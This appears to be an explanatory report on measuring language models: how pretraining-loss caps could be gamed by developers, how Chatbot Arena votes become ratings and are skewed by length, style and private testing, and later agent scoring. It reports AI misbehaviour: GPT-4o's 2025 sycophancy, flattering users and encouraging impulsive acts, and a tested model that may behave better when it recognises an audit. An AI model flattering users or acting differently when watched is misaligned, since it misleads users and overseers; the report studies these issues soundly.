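Developers normally want their models to score well on tests. A limit on how low a base model's loss could go would reverse this incentive, because a developer whose model was too good could avoid the limit by making the loss look worse.

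*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates this with a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. The model could still be extremely capable, since very little depends on using that letter.

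A less extreme version would be harder to notice. Suppose one token in 100 contains a Z, and a developer makes the model give each of these tokens a billionth of its previous probability. The average loss rises by ln(10<sup>9</sup>)/100, or about 0.21. OpenAI's best internal model, with a loss of 0.73, would then score 0.94, which is worse than GPT-4. An auditor would find this trick at once by looking at the loss of each token, but not by looking only at the average.

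Kaplan lists methods that look more like ordinary engineering, as 机器之心 reports:

- Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining. Changing this schedule can leave the loss higher without harming the model that eventually comes out of reinforcement learning.
- They can add a second training goal alongside next-token prediction, or switch to text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several passes instead of predicting one token after another.
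- They can let the format of the test text drift away from the format the model trained on.

Developers could also move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, so the model would do part of its ordinary learning after they had recorded its loss. Any limit on a "base model" depends on where the developer decides pretraining ends.

Companies may have honest reasons for some of these changes. Larsen and colleagues think it would be hard to decide what counts as gaming if a company trains a model to predict several tokens at once or adopts an unusual tokenizer. They propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model to bring out any ability the company has hidden. They expect auditors to catch blatant cases and would still welcome a cap on loss, although they prefer other limits.

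Kaplan's argument against relying on loss is partly economic. Customers pay for what the finished model can do, so a bad loss costs the developer almost nothing. To get a bad score on a capability index, a company must either sell a worse product or misreport its results, which an auditor is more likely to detect. This is a good argument for measuring finished models, but it applies only when a company wants to look weak. A company that wants to look strong has a motive to train for the benchmarks in the index, but gains little in the market by improving its loss on a private set of code.

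### Saturation, forecasts and computing power

Both companies track loss partly because in practice it keeps distinguishing models as they improve. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, and faulty questions can make it useless earlier, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's loss test could distinguish GPT-3.5 from GPT-4 and can still distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, from the internal model, at 0.732. An index of many benchmarks can also keep rising, but only if people keep writing harder benchmarks.

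In principle, loss has a lower limit, the *E* in the scaling law, but its value is unknown. Pachocki counts this among the problems with the measure, along with the difficulty of comparing companies and the lack of a link to tests that developers can use to decide what to do. Near the limit, large gains in understanding might appear as tiny changes in loss, and nobody would know how close a model was to it.

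Developers can also measure loss early, before reinforcement learning starts, and without having to think of each ability and write a test for it. They can estimate a large model's loss before training it by fitting a scaling law to smaller models and extending the curve. Kaplan accepts this use and calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

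Such a forecast predicts only loss. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A developer might have known in advance that a model would reach 0.76 on that scale, but not that it would begin to produce major mathematics there. Multiple-choice scores are also harder to forecast than the probability a model assigns to the right answer.

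Loss also describes a model before release better than the most common alternative, the amount of computing power used to train it, because loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods and a count of operations doesn't. Laws in California and New York apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. Better methods had made them stronger for the same amount of computing.

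So the two companies disagree less than it might seem from their posts. Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning while adding a capability index measured after all training. The evidence favours Kaplan on comparing finished models, since loss puts GPT-4.5 ahead of o3 and so cannot be used to decide which is more capable. Loss is still the more direct way to notice that pretraining has suddenly begun to improve, because reinforcement learning does not obscure the change.

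### What the records cannot separate

The published figures cover a few dozen models at most, and some are not independent. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, as expected if they share a base model. METR's 13 points may therefore come from fewer than 13 pretraining runs. OpenAI also chose which test text to use and which models to include.

Because bigger models, better data, new training methods and more reinforcement learning all arrived over the same years, a curve of loss against release date cannot show which of them mattered. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against the computing power used in training, which would at least separate the effect of more computing power from that of better methods. To measure what a lower loss contributes to the finished model, a developer would have to apply the same reinforcement learning to several base models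 with different losses, then apply different amounts of it to one base model.

Anthropic has published something close to the first half of that experiment, but for misbehaviour instead of capability. It put four models through later training at about the same time and then gave them an automated audit, in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The scores, as 机器之心 reports them, improved with the strength of the base model:

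| Model, from weakest base to strongest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence that stronger pretraining helps models learn good behaviour. The four models differ in size as well as loss, so the table cannot show which made the difference. Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested, and a model may behave better when it recognises an audit.

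## Public votes on whole responses

Prediction loss does not measure whether people like a model's answers. The largest public record of which answers people like comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023. The site later became LMArena, and its operators renamed it Arena in January 2026.

A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two models side by side, without the models' names. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote. The vote covers the whole response, and the voter gives no reason for it.

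### From votes to ratings

A plain share of wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model *m* a single strength *ξ<sub>m</sub>*:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi_B-\xi_A}}$$

To find the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, a program minimises the same kind of loss that developers use for token predictions.

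The public ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists Claude Fable 5 first in the first week of September 2026 with 1507 points, Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505 and Kimi K3 twelfth with 1489. With an 18-point lead over Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5 should win 1/(1 + 10^(−18/400)), or 52.6%, of the votes between the two.

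| Rating gap | Expected share of votes for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 2 points (first and second place) | 50.3% |
| 18 points (first and twelfth place) | 52.6% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

A user who compared the first and twelfth models would prefer the first only about five more times in every hundred conversations. The two-point gap between the top two models is too small to matter, and confirming it would take more than 100,000 direct votes between them.

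Giving each model a single strength rating also implies that odds multiply. If A beats B two to one and B beats C three to one, A should beat C six to one, even if voters have never compared A with C. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1.8 million votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that it fails for closely related models. Between two versions of one model, the logarithm of the odds is 1.37 times as large as the ratings imply, so a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models.

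This is probably because two similar answers differ in only a few details, so a small improvement decides the vote, while personal taste matters more between very different answers. Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard. But direct votes between a new version and the old one are a better measure of how often the new one wins, because the ratings understate the difference.

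### Real questions and unlisted qualities

Arena's voters ask their own questions and judge the answers. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes in more than 100 languages. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 600 topics, from poetry to database queries, and the largest topic made up only 1% of the prompts. New prompts arrive every day, so developers cannot train on the exact questions in advance, as they can with a fixed benchmark.

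Votes also need no reference or list of criteria. A travel plan with no errors can still be useless to the person who asked for it, and a joke with no faulty words can still be unfunny. A stiff but accurate translation loses few points under MQM, but a reader can vote for a livelier one. The opinion of the person who asked is about as direct a measure as possible of qualities like tone, usefulness and the right amount of detail.

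Votes are weaker evidence of accuracy. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students rejudge a sample of the same pairs, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts online. The original voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. However, each pair matched GPT-4 Turbo with a much weaker model, and GPT-4 Turbo won 76% to 81% of the pairs according to the voters and 83% to 89% according to the experts. Ignoring ties, random votes cast at those rates would agree with the experts 67% to 75% of the time, so the reported agreement is much less impressive than it looks.

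Voters and experts still both put GPT-4 Turbo far ahead, but thousands of votes do not cancel out mistakes that many voters share. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Hosking's crowd workers also missed most errors in assertively worded answers. Arena's users are mostly hobbyists and researchers, so their preferences may differ from those of other groups, such as hospital staff.

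### Length and formatting

In 2024 GPT-4o mini ranked surprisingly high on the site and Anthropic's Claude models surprisingly low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, tests whether voters were rewarding long and heavily formatted answers. It adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})}=\xi_A-\xi_B+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2+\gamma_3z_3+\gamma_4z_4$$

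Each *z* compares the two answers on one feature: lists, headers, bold text or length in tokens. For length, the program divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum, so 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, but 520 against 500 gives 0.02. It then rescales the features to make them comparable and estimates the models' strengths and the effects of style (*γ*) together. The resulting "style-controlled" ratings estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

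The effect of length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One extra unit of length on the rescaled measure multiplies the odds of winning by *e*<sup>0.249</sup>, or 1.28, so if two models were equally strong, the longer answer would win 56% of votes. This advantage equals 43 rating points, more than twice the gap between first and twelfth place in September 2026.

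The table shows how the control changed some models' ranks:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Formatting affects these votes more than its small coefficients suggest. Controlling for formatting alone raised Claude 3 Opus eight places in the ranking, while controlling for length alone raised it two. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a regression that includes both features splits their shared effect between them. When length is left out, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111.

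LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. Longer answers may win because they are better, for example because they explain the reasoning behind a solution. Adding the missing alcohol warning to the velmorin answer makes it five words longer. The regression treats those words the same as padding, so if they win a vote, it attributes part of the win to length and too little to the model. To separate the effects of content and style, researchers would have to randomly show voters plain or formatted versions of the same content, or versions with or without padding. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials. Model judges would not be a neutral substitute for voters, since they have also had length biases.

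### Private testing and the best of many scores

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused the site of favouring large companies. They found that some developers tested many unreleased variants under code names and could publish only the best score. From January to March 2025 they traced 27 private variants to Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. The paper discloses that several of the researchers, including the lead authors, worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

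Picking the highest of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest score is usually a lucky one. As a test, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. The operators replied that this was ordinary statistical noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise.

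The two sides disagree about how much testing multiple variants raises a score. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, although more variants should produce a larger gain. Arena objects that the simulation assumes an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes come in. A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate if the variants are identical. After 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical variants would be about 14 points too high on average.

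Real variants are not identical, though. If voters prefer one of them, its lead will last however many new votes are cast. Arena considers this good because the tests help developers find their best model, but it is good only if the voters' favourite is also the best model for other purposes. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta's Maverick reached second place in April 2025, possibly because the version on the site was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the public one.

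Private tests also give developers users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. They trained a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data. This raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, so the experiment did not measure a gain in human votes. The result still suggests that a model can adapt to the kind of question Arena's users ask without improving much elsewhere.

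Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants in private and withdraw them. If a tested model becomes public, its score remains "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The new votes help correct scores that were high by luck, but companies that can afford many variants still have more chances to find one that voters like. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score.

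### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, but also fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the model's sycophancy after an update to user feedback. OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so we do not know how much of the sycophancy came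 from the ratings alone.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between paired answers and how they used the product. The results were good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and followed the users' feedback. A test based on immediate approval was unlikely to catch a fault that came partly from training for immediate approval. A user may enjoy hearing that a reckless plan is brilliant, give the answer a thumbs-up and regret it a month later. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

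OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release for sycophancy even when user tests look good.

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

An absolute verdict, such as a thumbs-down or a vote of "both are bad", can change while the model stays the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of fixed models. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose in every pair, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

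Preferences between the models were more stable. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. New voters cannot explain the whole rise in "bad" votes, because people who kept voting for at least a month also became harsher. Chen and colleagues think better models raised people's expectations. Harder prompts could also produce more "bad" votes. The rise persisted after controls for language, topic and difficulty, but the data did not include the prompts themselves.

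More thumbs-downs this year than last don't necessarily mean that the product has become worse, because users' standards may have risen. A developer could measure how much those standards have changed by collecting votes on an old, unchanged model over the same period.

### The leaderboard in 2026

The ranking is still based on the Bradley-Terry model, usually with style control. The search leaderboard has left style control off by default since August 2025, because style affects votes differently there. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes several other adjustments. Frequent pairings get less weight, so popular models do not dominate the estimate. Filters remove votes from people with abnormal voting patterns, votes on prompts that ask a model for its name, and most copies of very common prompts.

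In March 2026 the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into votes between two models, and since May those votes have counted. They brought two new biases. People favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression, as style control does for length.

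Each model now has a rank and a range of ranks that its margin of error allows. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above that model's highest plausible score. In the September ranking, Claude Opus 4.6's highest plausible score was 1509 and the leader's lowest was 1502, so Opus might really be first.

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached annualized revenue of $100 million by June. Arena has a conflict of interest because it sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, so outsiders need to be able to check its calculation. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* provides the code. Arena also uses its votes to run Max, a service that sends each prompt to the model predicted to answer it best.

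### Why one response won

Suppose one model gives the right dose of velmorin in a curt sentence, and another gives a tenfold overdose in a friendly answer with a neat list. If a voter picks the second, the first model's developer cannot tell whether tone, layout or the voter's belief in the wrong dose decided the vote. More votes would show how often the model loses, but not which words to change.

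Adding features to the regression partly answers the question. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends style control to emotional tone and emoji, but this analysis is also observational. In a draft paper, the economist Caoui treats votes as consumer choices between models and estimates that better model intelligence accounts for 61% of the average user's welfare gain, and 71% for coding.

Such estimates are averages, so they cannot explain a particular vote. They also cover only measured features, and Arena's style and tone features do not include accuracy. To find out how many votes an answer loses for each false claim, a researcher would have to check the claims in each answer and add the number of false ones to the regression, where these local scores could help explain the holistic ones.

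*SocialArena* (2026), a role-playing benchmark, has annotators apply detailed criteria and justify every preference in writing. The longer answer won only 51% of comparisons, but the answers were short, with a median difference of three tokens between winner and loser. Length therefore had little chance to matter, so the result does not show that giving reasons removes the bias toward longer answers.

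Arena has moved towards local scoring for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its Agent Arena leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, measures events within a session, such as a failed command or a correction by the user. One of its scores, Steerability, at first counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Since September, the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge. A score for command-line work had the same problem until October, when Arena began counting failures per command and using a model judge to decide which failures were the agent's fault.
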